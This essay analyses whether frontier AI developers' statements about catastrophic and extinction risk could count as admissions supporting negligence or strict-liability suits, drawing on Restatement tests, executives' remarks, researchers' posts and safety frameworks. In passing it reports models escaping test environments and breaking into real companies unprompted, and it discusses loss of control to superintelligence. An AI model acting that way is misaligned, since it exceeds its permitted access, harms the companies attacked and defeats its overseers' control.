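# AI developers' statements on extinction risk as evidence in liability lawsuits

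## The legal test and the meaning of an admission

Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have warned for years that the technology could end in catastrophe. Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". In 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that AI will go "really, really badly" at about 25%. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes both men. Four nonprofit groups filed the suit in San Francisco in November 2026 to restrain five developers.

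A person injured by an AI system might use developers' statements about extinction risk to seek damages. Warnings usually help protect the company that issues them, as a label on a ladder helps its maker when a customer falls, but an AI developer's warning could help the injured person instead. Under one branch of American tort law (the law of compensation for injuries), a defendant can owe damages no matter how careful it was, provided that its activity remains gravely dangerous even when done carefully. A developer's public statement that the danger is grave, and that nobody yet knows how to remove it, bears directly on that condition. How much the statement helps the injured person depends on the wording of the condition and on what sort of admission, if any, the statement amounts to.

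### Negligence and strict liability

Each US state has its own tort law, most of which judges have made case by case. The default rule in every state is negligence, under which a defendant pays if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that this rule already applies to frontier developers. Strict liability, the exception, makes a defendant pay for harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution.

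Blasting is the standard example of strict liability. Suppose a construction firm dynamites rock and the foundation of a nearby house cracks. In a negligence suit, the owner has to show what the firm did wrong, such as using too large a charge, which can be hard to prove when the explosion has destroyed the evidence. Under strict liability, the owner has to show only that the blast cracked the foundation.

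Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, argues that the lost evidence is a poor reason for the exception, because a court could make negligence easier to prove instead. Two other reasons he reviews apply more easily to AI. First, courts are badly placed to decide whether, how much and where a firm should have been blasting, and strict liability pushes the firm to weigh those questions itself. Second, the firm endangers its neighbors, who do nothing to endanger it in return.

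Under strict liability, a plaintiff must prove causation. Maine's highest court adopted strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities in *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (2009), but the Dyers still had to prove that the blasting had damaged their property. Someone suing an AI developer may find causation harder to prove than a homeowner does. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a person whose bank login a criminal steals with an AI system's help. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose system it was.

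### The wording of the two tests

Judges deciding whether an activity carries strict liability, as blasting does, usually start from a Restatement. The Restatements are summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practicing lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow them but don't have to. Two versions are in use, and their wording differs.

Under the newer test, § 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts (text reproduced by Lewis & Clark Law School), an activity is abnormally dangerous if it meets two conditions. It must create "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when all actors use reasonable care, and it must be "not one of common usage". A risk can be highly significant because harm is likely, because the possible harm is enormous, or both, which is why remarks about small chances of extinction are of interest.

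The phrase about all actors covers the users of a model as well as its developer, and a terrorist who asks a chatbot for help with a pathogen is not using reasonable care. A developer can therefore argue that its warnings about misuse concern a risk outside the definition. That argument is weaker for its warnings about models that escape human control.

In a comment reprinted in Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability*, the drafters observe that a blaster acts for its own benefit, is "almost certainly aware" of the dangers and cannot remove them by taking care. A developer that has published its fears looks much like that blaster. But the drafters add that blasting causes harm essentially alone, without much contribution from the victim or anyone else. Much of the harm from AI, by contrast, involves a user's actions.

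The older version of the test, § 520 of the Restatement (Second), gives the court six factors to consider together. The notes to California's model jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 460. Strict Liability for Ultrahazardous Activities* (2024), list them ("ultrahazardous" is the older word for "abnormally dangerous"). A developer's public statements can be fairly strong evidence on four of the factors.

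| Factor in § 520 | Can a developer's words bear on it? |
|---|---|
| (a) A high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings | Yes: percentages that executives have put on catastrophe |
| (b) Likelihood that the resulting harm will be great | Yes: talk of mass death or extinction |
| (c) Inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care | Yes: concessions that nobody can reliably control the models |
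| (d) Extent to which the activity is not of common usage | A little: the number of firms doing it matters more |
| (e) Inappropriateness of the activity to its location | Hardly at all |
| (f) Extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community | Yes, in both directions: developers also promise cures and growth |

Simons calls the six-factor test "spongy and indeterminate", and he counts the Third Restatement's removal of factor (f), which its drafters expressly disavowed, among its most important changes. The change matters to an AI plaintiff because under § 520 a developer can argue that the medical discoveries it expects outweigh the disasters it fears, and a judge may agree. Under § 20 the value of the activity is not a direct factor. But the plaintiff does not choose which test applies. California's jury instruction still rests on the Second Restatement, and Anthropic, Google,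 Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California.

Common usage is less of an obstacle for plaintiffs if they define the activity as training and releasing a model rather than using one. California courts ask whether "the great mass of mankind" or many people in the community customarily carry on the activity, according to a definition quoted by the legal research service Trellis. Millions of people use AI models, but only a handful of firms train frontier models. A developer will therefore want the court to look at everyday use.

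Both versions also limit the harm that counts. Section 20 covers only physical harm, including property damage, which could exclude much of the harm AI systems have caused so far. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, thinks the doctrine could extend to the computer break-ins that OpenAI's models carried out during testing that summer, but concedes that it has traditionally excluded data theft and financial loss. Under § 519 of the Second Restatement, the plaintiff's harm must also be of the kind whose possibility makes the activity abnormally dangerous. An executive's stated fear of extinction therefore does not help someone libeled by a chatbot. The victim of an AI-driven attack on a hospital's computers has a stronger argument for relying on it, especially if the developer's warnings named cyberattacks.

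Scholarship that relies on developers' own words faces a tension between arguing that AI is unpredictable and showing that its harms are foreseeable. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues for strict liability on the ground that AI's creators acknowledge that they do not know what it can do. She applies § 520's six factors to a tool that hospitals use to select patients for extra care, and which favored White patients over Black ones. Part of her case is that AI's unpredictability makes its harms almost impossible to foresee. That argument is consistent with § 520, which does not contain the word "foreseeable". Under § 20, however, a plaintiff who relies too heavily on the developer's ignorance risks failing the first condition, which requires a foreseeable risk.

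### Who decides, and what courts have decided so far

In most states the judge, not the jury, decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. California has treated this as a question of law since *Luthringer v. Moore* (1948). Under the state's model instruction, the judge fills in the name of the activity and tells the jurors that it is ultrahazardous. The jurors then decide whether the defendant carried it on, whether the plaintiff suffered the kind of harm one would anticipate from it, and whether the activity was a substantial factor in causing that harm. An executive's remark about catastrophe may therefore matter most in written argument to the judge, well before a jury sits.

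The rule that judges decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous has exceptions. Missouri treats the question as one of law at first but ultimately one of fact, according to vLex's *Whether an Activity Is Ultrahazardous or Abnormally Dangerous* (2016). In a Kansas class action by residents who blamed BP for contamination, the trial judge ruled for the class as a matter of law, but the appellate court reversed him and reinstated a verdict for the defendants, leaving the question with the jury.

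As of November 2026, no US court appears to have classed the development of AI as abnormally dangerous. Porcaro, writing in July, thought it "a matter of time" before someone made the argument in court. The nearest ruling concerns product liability. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* recounts that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (May 2025), a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot as a product and let product liability claims over it go forward. Such claims normally depend on a defect in the thing sold, so the ruling leaves open whether making chatbots is abnormally dangerous in itself.

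Plaintiffs have a mixed record in persuading courts to treat new activities as ultrahazardous. California judges have accepted the test-firing of a large rocket motor, perhaps the closest analogy to frontier AI because only a few technically advanced firms do it. But van der Merwe and colleagues describe courts as "quite hesitant" to lengthen the list, and Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities* supports this with refusals for shipping a hazardous chemical by rail through a metropolitan area, manufacturing PCBs, and making and selling handguns. The handgun cases are awkward for anyone suing over a released model, because the courts attributed the danger to the gun's use, not its sale.

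The sandblasting case on the same list, *Anderson v. Marathon Petroleum* (1986), is more encouraging for people suing AI developers than it looks. The plaintiff lost for failing to show that sandblasting carries a serious risk of injury even when people take precautions. Plaintiffs have usually had to hire experts to prove this kind of point. Someone suing an AI developer might prove part of it with the developer's own account of its safety problems, which is the strongest reason to think the statements could matter.

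### What an admission is

Lawyers use "admission" in two very different senses. An executive's public remark, such as a chief executive telling an interviewer that AI has a one in four chance of ending in disaster, can be an admission in only one of them.

A recording of the interview is evidence that he said it, and sometimes the plaintiff needs no more than that. If the dispute is over whether the company could have anticipated a danger, the fact that its chief executive was discussing the danger on television is informative whether or not his figure was reliable. According to the notes to California's instruction, a defendant need not have been aware that its activity was abnormally dangerous. It is enough that the defendant reasonably should have recognized the likelihood of harm to people such as the plaintiff.

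The plaintiff also needs some truth in the remark to show that the risk really is highly significant. The rules of evidence let her offer an opponent's own statement to prove the truth of its contents, despite the ban on hearsay, but they don't determine how much weight it deserves. The executive may have had no better basis for one in four than for one in forty, and the company can have him testify to that or call experts who think the figure absurd. Lawyers call such a remark an evidentiary admission. In 2011 the drafters of the federal rules replaced the word "admission" with "an opposing party's statement", partly because a statement can qualify without admitting anything.

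A judicial admission is a formal concession in a lawsuit that binds the party making it. A company makes one when it concedes an allegation in its answer to the complaint, signs a stipulation, or responds "admitted" to a written request from the other side. Under Rule 36 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a fact admitted in response to such a request is "conclusively established" unless the court lets the party withdraw the admission. The company cannot introduce evidence to contradict the admitted fact, but the admission applies only in that lawsuit.

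The plaintiff can try to turn a chief executive's public statement about risk into a binding judicial admission. She might ask the developer to admit that he made the statement, and then to admit that its models pose the risk he described. A competent defense lawyer will admit that he made the statement but deny the risk. The first admission is binding, but the plaintiff must still prove that the statement was true. Judicial admissions bind parties on facts, not on questions of law, so a judge could still find that an activity is not abnormally dangerous even if the developer conceded that it was.

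### The suit that could actually happen

There would be no courts after an extinction, and even a much smaller catastrophe would prevent a plaintiff from collecting damages. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, explains that the award would bankrupt the developer or that the disaster would leave no working legal system to enforce it. The realistic plaintiff is someone hurt in a smaller event, who would cite developers' warnings of far worse harm as evidence of the kind of activity that caused the injury.

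Weil wants courts to go further and make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe even if it did not happen. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost of that risk was $2 billion, so he would award each plaintiff $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation for the harm. He acknowledges that current doctrine is an obstacle. An executive's offhand percentage for the risk from AI in general would also be a poor substitute for an estimate of the risk from one deployment.

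The same statements could also help a plaintiff show that a developer negligently ignored a danger it had described, or that it failed to warn customers of a risk that was "known" or "knowable" at the time of sale. California's jury instruction used those terms when the Judicial Council of California (2011) reviewed it. The statements could support punitive damages, but the plaintiff would ordinarily have to prove malice or recklessness, and a company that voiced its fears while working to reduce the risk can cite that work against either claim.

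## What executives, employees and companies have said about catastrophe

A plaintiff who wants to use developers' warnings in any of these ways first has to collect them, and the versions in circulation are often inaccurate. News reports drop words, give different dates and change what a percentage refers to. If a developer's lawyers can show that one quotation in the complaint does not match the recording, the judge may doubt the others. The plaintiff therefore needs the original recording or text of each statement and the job the speaker held at the time.

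### The extinction statement of May 2023

The statement with the most senior signatories is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released on May 30, 2023. The signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed as chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The list of signatories also includes Anthropic's president (Daniela Amodei), OpenAI's chief scientist and chief technology officer (Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati), and senior executives at Google and Microsoft.

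Nobody from Meta's leadership signed, as the Center pointed out in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Yann LeCun, who then led Meta's AI research, did not sign, though his fellow Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in 'risk of extinction'*. The Center lists two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as signatories. But Musk announced xAI only in July 2023, so a plaintiff would have to find out when the two men signed and whom they worked for at the time.

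The signatures should be easy to prove, because the Center verified them by email or personal contact, but they are limited evidence of what the signatories believed. The sentence they signed gives no probability, date or account of how AI would kill everyone. A person could sign it while thinking extinction very unlikely, if they believed that even a small chance deserved attention. The Center's press release went further. Its headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", whereas the signatories had compared only the priority that the two risks deserve. The release also located the danger in "advanced, future AI systems", which would help a developer sued over a current model. Both phrases are the Center's, so neither side should attribute them to the signatories.

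### What the chief executives have said

Altman's famous remark about the end of the world is weak evidence against OpenAI. He made it in 2015 in an onstage interview with Mike Curtis, Airbnb's vice president of engineering, at Airbnb's Open Air conference. *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* (Weinberger, 2015) reported it the same day in the words that the nonprofits quoted in their November 2026 complaint. The article follows the remark with a line about the great companies that would appear in the meantime. Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* gives a looser wording, in which Altman says "probably, most likely, sort of". If a recording survives, OpenAI's lawyers will want to use it as evidence.

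The bigger problem is that OpenAI did not exist when Altman made the remark. He was running Y Combinator, which invests in startups, and could not have been speaking for OpenAI. Shin (2023), writing in *Fortune*, also took the remark to be at least partly a joke.

A plaintiff would do better with a blog post that Altman published the same year. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". This was clearly not an offhand joke, and he explained that a system pursuing some unrelated goal could wipe people out because it had a use for the resources they consume. He doubted that humanity could be sure of surviving ("It may not be possible"). But he also wrote that other threats, such as an engineered virus, were more certain to happen and less likely to kill everyone, so by "greatest"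 he meant most severe, not most likely. The post has the same difficulty with dates as the conference remark, but it is good evidence of what Altman believed when he helped to start OpenAI.

Shin also quotes Altman telling the news outlet StrictlyVC, while he was OpenAI's chief executive, that the worst case could be "lights out" for humanity. OpenAI cannot disown this statement on the ground that he worked elsewhere, but it describes a worst case and gives no probability.

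Amodei has publicly estimated the risk several times. His range of 10% to 25% seems to date from an interview with the podcaster Logan Bartlett, Cartoon Avatars' *Dario Amodei's (CEO, Anthropic) AI Predictions Through 2030* (2023), released on October 6. On September 17, 2025, Jim VandeHei of Axios asked him on stage in Washington for his "p(doom)", the industry's shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he replied that he hated the term, then gave the 25% figure that the complaint quotes, along with a 75% chance that things go "really, really well". He gave the 10–25% range again in an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg, which appeared on June 17, 2026.

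It is unclear what the number measures. VandeHei asked about doom, and Amodei answered about things going badly. *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a summary of the Bloomberg interview on the transcript site CEOInterviews.AI, describes the outcome as "civilizational collapse", which some people would survive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes the same range as the probability that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* extends it to badly misused AI. A plaintiff who writes "Anthropic's chief executive sees a 25% chance of extinction" goes beyond his words. She should check the Bloomberg recording at about 1:05:49, shortly after Chang asks whether he sees parallels between himself and Oppenheimer. According to the same summary, he also argues there that Anthropic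 lowers the probability more than it raises it, which the company would want the judge to hear.

Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, leaves less room for argument about wording, because he wrote it himself. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes it as a 38-page warning that superhuman AI will do "civilization-level damage" unless people intervene quickly and wisely. But Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work through the internet as a person would. If a less capable model injured the plaintiff, Anthropic would say that the essay was about a different kind of system, though the company's own advertising of that model's abilities might make this awkward to argue.

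Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, according to Axios, which does not say when or where he said so. A plaintiff would still have to find the original statement. In July 2025, after xAI released its model Grok 4, he said "Most likely it'll be good", and added that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, since he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. This might be more useful than the percentage to a plaintiff seeking punitive damages, because it sounds as if he recognized the danger and decided to go ahead anyway, although his lawyers would call it gallows humor. Musk had also signed a March 2023 open letter seeking a pause in AI development (Los Angeles Times, 2023).

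The main item on record from Hassabis is his signature on the 2023 statement. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, went into slightly more detail on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2025, saying he was optimistic about p(doom) but "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Axios omits some words between those two remarks, so the podcast is the safer source to quote.

### The exchange of September 2026

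The bluntest statements come from employees. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) dates the post to Monday, September 7, while *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) dates his resignation to that Tuesday. The post's timestamp would settle the discrepancy, which could matter because a company can more easily disown what a former employee says.

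Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and "express fear privately". This is secondhand evidence of what those executives think, but it is a valuable lead because a plaintiff whose case survives the early motions can demand internal messages and question the executives under oath.

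Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems behave as people intend), replied within hours that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human.

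Hubinger also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", a sentence quoted in Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'* but left out of most retellings. His worry was superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. A year earlier, in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had judged the risk of Anthropic's deployed models contributing to catastrophe through misaligned actions "very low, but not fully negligible". Hubinger was one of that report's internal reviewers. If a plaintiff quoted the 10% without the sentence about present models, Anthropic would probably quote that sentence in response.

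Litigants will also argue over whom his pronouns refer to. He attributes the belief that AI could kill everyone to "we", which might mean Anthropic, its researchers or AI researchers generally. He gives the percentage as his own view ("I personally"). He also says "we" lack a plan, and there the context points fairly clearly to Anthropic, so that statement is the easiest of the three to use against the company.

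Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research lead, took more care to separate his views from his employer's, opening his thread by stating that he was writing in a personal capacity. (Axios calls him the scalable-oversight lead, while Nolan says his team is Cognitive Oversight.) He claimed that AI developers believe their technology "could cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years, and that senior employees generally worry more than junior ones. He did not give a numerical estimate of the risk.

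Marks's comments on existing systems may be more useful to a plaintiff than Hubinger's percentage. He wrote that researchers have methods to "nudge AIs towards better behavior" but "nothing that can robustly align them". He pointed to recent cases in which models from several developers hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies, though nobody had asked them to. A person whose employer suffered such a break-in could quote him without having to connect her injury to human extinction.

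About a day after Coxon's post, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him as writing that if superintelligence is built without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", in which case "most people could die". A director's statements are generally stronger evidence against a company than a researcher's, but OpenAI could dispute whether Christiano wrote these before or after joining the board.

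### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, Nolan reports, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Marks signed it and described many of his peers as desperate to slow down. In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", dated September 12, 2026, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and that Musk posted "Dario is right".

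CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* dates the three men's support to October and reports that Hubinger, the Anthropic employee who prompted it, gave "a 10% chance", when Hubinger had written more than 10%. Both errors are small, but a complaint that copied them would also be wrong.

These documents support a negligence claim fairly directly. A chief executive who has called for a slower pace will struggle to testify that his company's pace was reasonable, unless he can show that slowing down alone would only have let a less careful developer take the lead. The documents' effect on strict liability is less obvious. A developer could cite its own call for a slowdown to argue that a coordinated slowdown would make frontier AI safe, so reasonable care can remove the danger and the activity fails the § 20 test. The plaintiff would answer that a slowdown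 only gives developers time to look for a safety method that nobody has found.

### Five questions to ask of each statement

These statements differ so much that a pile of them proves little until someone sorts it. Five questions do most of the sorting.

1. **Who was speaking, and in what capacity?** A remark by a sitting chief executive is easier to use against the company than one by a former employee, or by a future chief executive who worked elsewhere at the time.
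2. **Was it about today's systems or future ones?** The plaintiff's injury will have come from a model that already existed.
3. **What harm did the speaker have in mind?** Extinction, the collapse of civilization and things going badly are different events, and the plaintiff has suffered none of the first two.
4. **How likely did the speaker think it was, and over what period?** A 10% chance within a decade works out at roughly 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. A 25% chance with no period can't be converted into anything.
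5. **Did the speaker assume that safeguards would be in place?** Under § 20 only the danger that survives reasonable care counts.

| Statement | Capacity | Which systems | Harm | Likelihood and period | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | Chief executives and others, listed with job titles | Not specified | Extinction | None given | Not specified |
| Altman at Open Air, 2015 | Head of Y Combinator | Not specified | "End of the world" | "Probably most likely"; no period | Not specified |
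| Altman to StrictlyVC | Chief executive of OpenAI | Not specified | "Lights out" for humanity | Worst case; no figure | Not specified |
| Amodei at Axios, September 2025 | Chief executive of Anthropic | AI in general | Things going "really, really badly" | 25%; no period | Not specified |
| Amodei on Bloomberg, June 2026 | Chief executive of Anthropic | AI in general | Civilizational collapse (in a website's summary) | 10–25%; no period | Says Anthropic lowers the risk |
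| Musk, as Axios reports | Founder of xAI; occasion not given | AI in general | "Doom", undefined | Up to 20%; no period | Not specified |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Alignment science lead at Anthropic; figure is personal | Future; calls present risk low | Death of all humans | Over 10% in a decade | No plan yet for superintelligence |
| Marks, September 2026 | Anthropic research lead, in a personal capacity | Present and future | Extinction or similarly bad | Possible in "the next few years"; no figure | Current methods only "nudge" |
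| Christiano, September 2026 | Joining OpenAI's board | Future superintelligence | Loss of control; most people could die | "I expect"; no period | Assumes alignment has not improved |

Only Hubinger gives both a number and a period, and he is also the clearest in excluding today's models. A plaintiff could reply by quoting his statement that recursive self-improvement "is happening faster than we thought". Amodei likewise wrote in his September essay that the process was "starting to happen across the industry". If the dangerous activity is building successor models, it is already under way, whatever the risk from the model on sale. That argument works better for someone injured by a model during testing or development than for an ordinary customer.

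The percentages may not be worth much. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that people hear 10% from an "alignment science lead" and take it for an expert estimate, although no one has observed an AI-caused extinction and no field has a record of predicting one. Hubinger's figure is not unusual among researchers. Nolan cites a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe from AI, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of it. But their agreement could be the result of guessing from the same thin evidence. Axios adds that people inside a laboratory can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

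Plaintiffs are most likely to overreach on the question about safeguards. Someone who gives a 25% chance of disaster is presumably averaging over many futures, including ones in which companies cut corners and governments do nothing. Some of that 25% is the risk of carelessness, which shouldn't count under § 20. Pichai's "underlying" risk sounds like the danger before anyone responds to it, which is even further from what the test measures. Hubinger's sentence about having no plan and Marks's about having no robust method are much closer, even though neither contains a number, because they describe what the most careful people in the field cannot yet do.

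### How the record differs between companies

Anthropic has the fullest record of such statements. Its chief executive has publicly put the probability of catastrophe at 25%, senior employees have spoken unusually bluntly, and the company has issued warnings under its own name, including the risk factors in its October 2026 share prospectus. In June 2026 it warned that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks" of people losing control of AI. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* reproduces that passage, but a lawyer would want Anthropic's own publication. Because the company itself gave the warning, it could not be dismissed as an employee's personal view, though "might increase" is a much weaker claim than the chief executive's 25%.

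OpenAI's record is nearly as long but harder to use as evidence. Altman's most quoted words predate the company, and his statements as its chief executive describe a worst case. The better material is recent and includes, besides Christiano's statements, a blog post that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in early September 2026. Nolan reports that Pachocki called racing toward self-improving AI risky and favored both voluntary slowing and binding rules.

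A plaintiff suing Google could cite the signatures of Hassabis and other executives, plus Pichai's remark. Nearly all the statements from xAI, now part of SpaceX, come from Musk, but xAI would find it difficult to portray them as one employee's private opinions, since he founded the company and leads SpaceX.

Of the five defendants in the November 2026 suit, Meta has given plaintiffs the least to quote. Its leaders did not sign in 2023, and its link to the later warnings is that some of its researchers signed *Pacing the Frontier*. When the nonprofits filed the suit, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs one of them, said that "the executives building these systems" had warned of catastrophic risks for years. That is a fair description of Altman, Amodei and Musk, but a doubtful one of Meta's leaders. Against Meta, a plaintiff would have to offer its rivals' statements as evidence of what any company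 in the business should have known. Anthropic has given plaintiffs the most to quote, which is awkward for anyone who wants developers to be candid about the risks.

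## Safety frameworks, system cards and investor filings

A developer can argue that an interview reflects one person's unscripted remarks, but it can't say that about a document it published under its own name. Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which list the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards they will add once a model has them, and system cards, which report the tests they ran on one model. Developers also write reports after accidents, and a company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement, the S-1, describing the risks to its business.

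These documents tend to be better evidence than interviews. A system card names the model, so readers don't have to guess whether the writer meant current systems or a future superintelligence. It often makes clear whether a result assumes safeguards are on. Several people typically draft and review it before an executive approves it, which makes it hard for the developer to dismiss the wording as a slip.

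The care taken in drafting these documents also works against the plaintiff. The company drafts the limits of an admission along with the admission, and a considered finding that a risk is "low" is about as hard for the plaintiff to dismiss as a considered finding of danger is for the company.

### What a threshold concedes

In a safety framework, a company defines in advance a level of capability at which a model could help cause a catastrophe, then tests its new models against that level. If a model reaches it, the company adds protections, such as filters that block certain requests or tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and describes the idea as safeguards in proportion to the risk. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework,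 and Google's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

| Framework | Dangers that have a threshold | What happens when a model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in key fields such as AI | Anthropic applies matching security and deployment safeguards |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself | At "High", safeguards before release; at "Critical", safeguards during development as well |
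| Google, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; models that might evade control | Google applies security measures and reviews whether its safeguards have made the risk manageable |

Anthropic's row doesn't include cyberattacks. According to its *Voluntary Commitments*, the company assesses them under a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, along with nuclear weapons, sabotage, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Nathan Calvin, who has also criticized the company over its draft AI bill, objects that this second framework is weaker and doesn't bind Anthropic at all on how it uses models internally. The AI blogger thezvi reproduces his objection in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A plaintiff hurt in an AI-driven cyberattack would still want to use the framework as evidence, because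 Anthropic names her kind of harm there.

A developer that publishes a threshold for a kind of harm, such as biological weapons, concedes that it anticipated that harm and can't tell a court otherwise. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI also acknowledges the scale of the harm it anticipated. The framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

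A threshold proves much less about the danger that remains after reasonable care, which is what § 20 of the Third Restatement measures. Google defines its thresholds as the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". Similarly, a quarry's written rule that everyone must stand 500 yards back from a large charge shows that the operator knows rocks fly, but not that rocks still hit people who obey the rule.

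A safety framework is mostly an argument that the right safeguards make a dangerous model safe enough to release, and a developer will offer it as evidence of that. Passages where the company doubts its safeguards or declines to promise a result are therefore more useful to a plaintiff than the thresholds. For example, Anthropic explains in its policy that it used to commit to reducing its own models' risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. It says it gave up this commitment because a careful company that paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace.

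That passage helps a plaintiff less under § 20 of the Third Restatement than it appears to, because that section concerns the danger that would remain if all actors took reasonable care, and Anthropic's explanation is about rivals who don't. A plaintiff could make better use of it in a negligence claim, by asking why a company should release a model whose risk it no longer commits to making acceptable.

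### Two findings from September 2026

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and explained the decision in a post called "Path to Astra". Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new attack on a hardened target given only a goal. Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so a litigant would have to check which version applied at the time.

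OpenAI itself placed Astra, an existing model, in a category it reserves for capabilities that could open unprecedented routes to severe harm. A plaintiff whose ventilator stopped during an attack that criminals ran with Astra could cite that plain statement and would not need Altman's old remark about the end of the world.

The same documents contain OpenAI's defense. It began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later, kept the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, and set the public version to refuse advanced cyber requests. Its framework allows the release of such a model only with safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, so by releasing Astra, OpenAI was also asserting that the remaining risk was acceptable. The plaintiff would reply that OpenAI was judging a model it was selling, and that she was hurt anyway. Her injury would show that the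 safeguards can fail, but not how often.

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 with a system card that either side in a liability lawsuit could cite. Anthropic found that the model had reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones. It rated the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as "low".

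These findings don't fit well with a claim under § 20 of the Third Restatement. Anthropic concedes a danger of misuse by people who intend to poison others, but it can argue that the definition excludes such misuse. The definition best fits a model that misbehaves even when everyone is careful, and Anthropic rates that danger "low". The Second Restatement may suit a plaintiff better. Its third factor is whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, and that factor doesn't expressly assume that criminals are careful too. A plaintiff in California, where the courts use the Second Restatement, could therefore make more use of CB-1 than one in a state that has adopted the Third.

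"Low" also does not give a probability. A low chance of an enormous harm can still be a highly significant risk, so a plaintiff would ask Anthropic's witnesses under oath how low they meant. She might also ask them why Bowman and colleagues had called the equivalent risk "very low, but not fully negligible" a year earlier. Anthropic may not have used the same scale both times, so the change in wording is not yet evidence that the danger grew.

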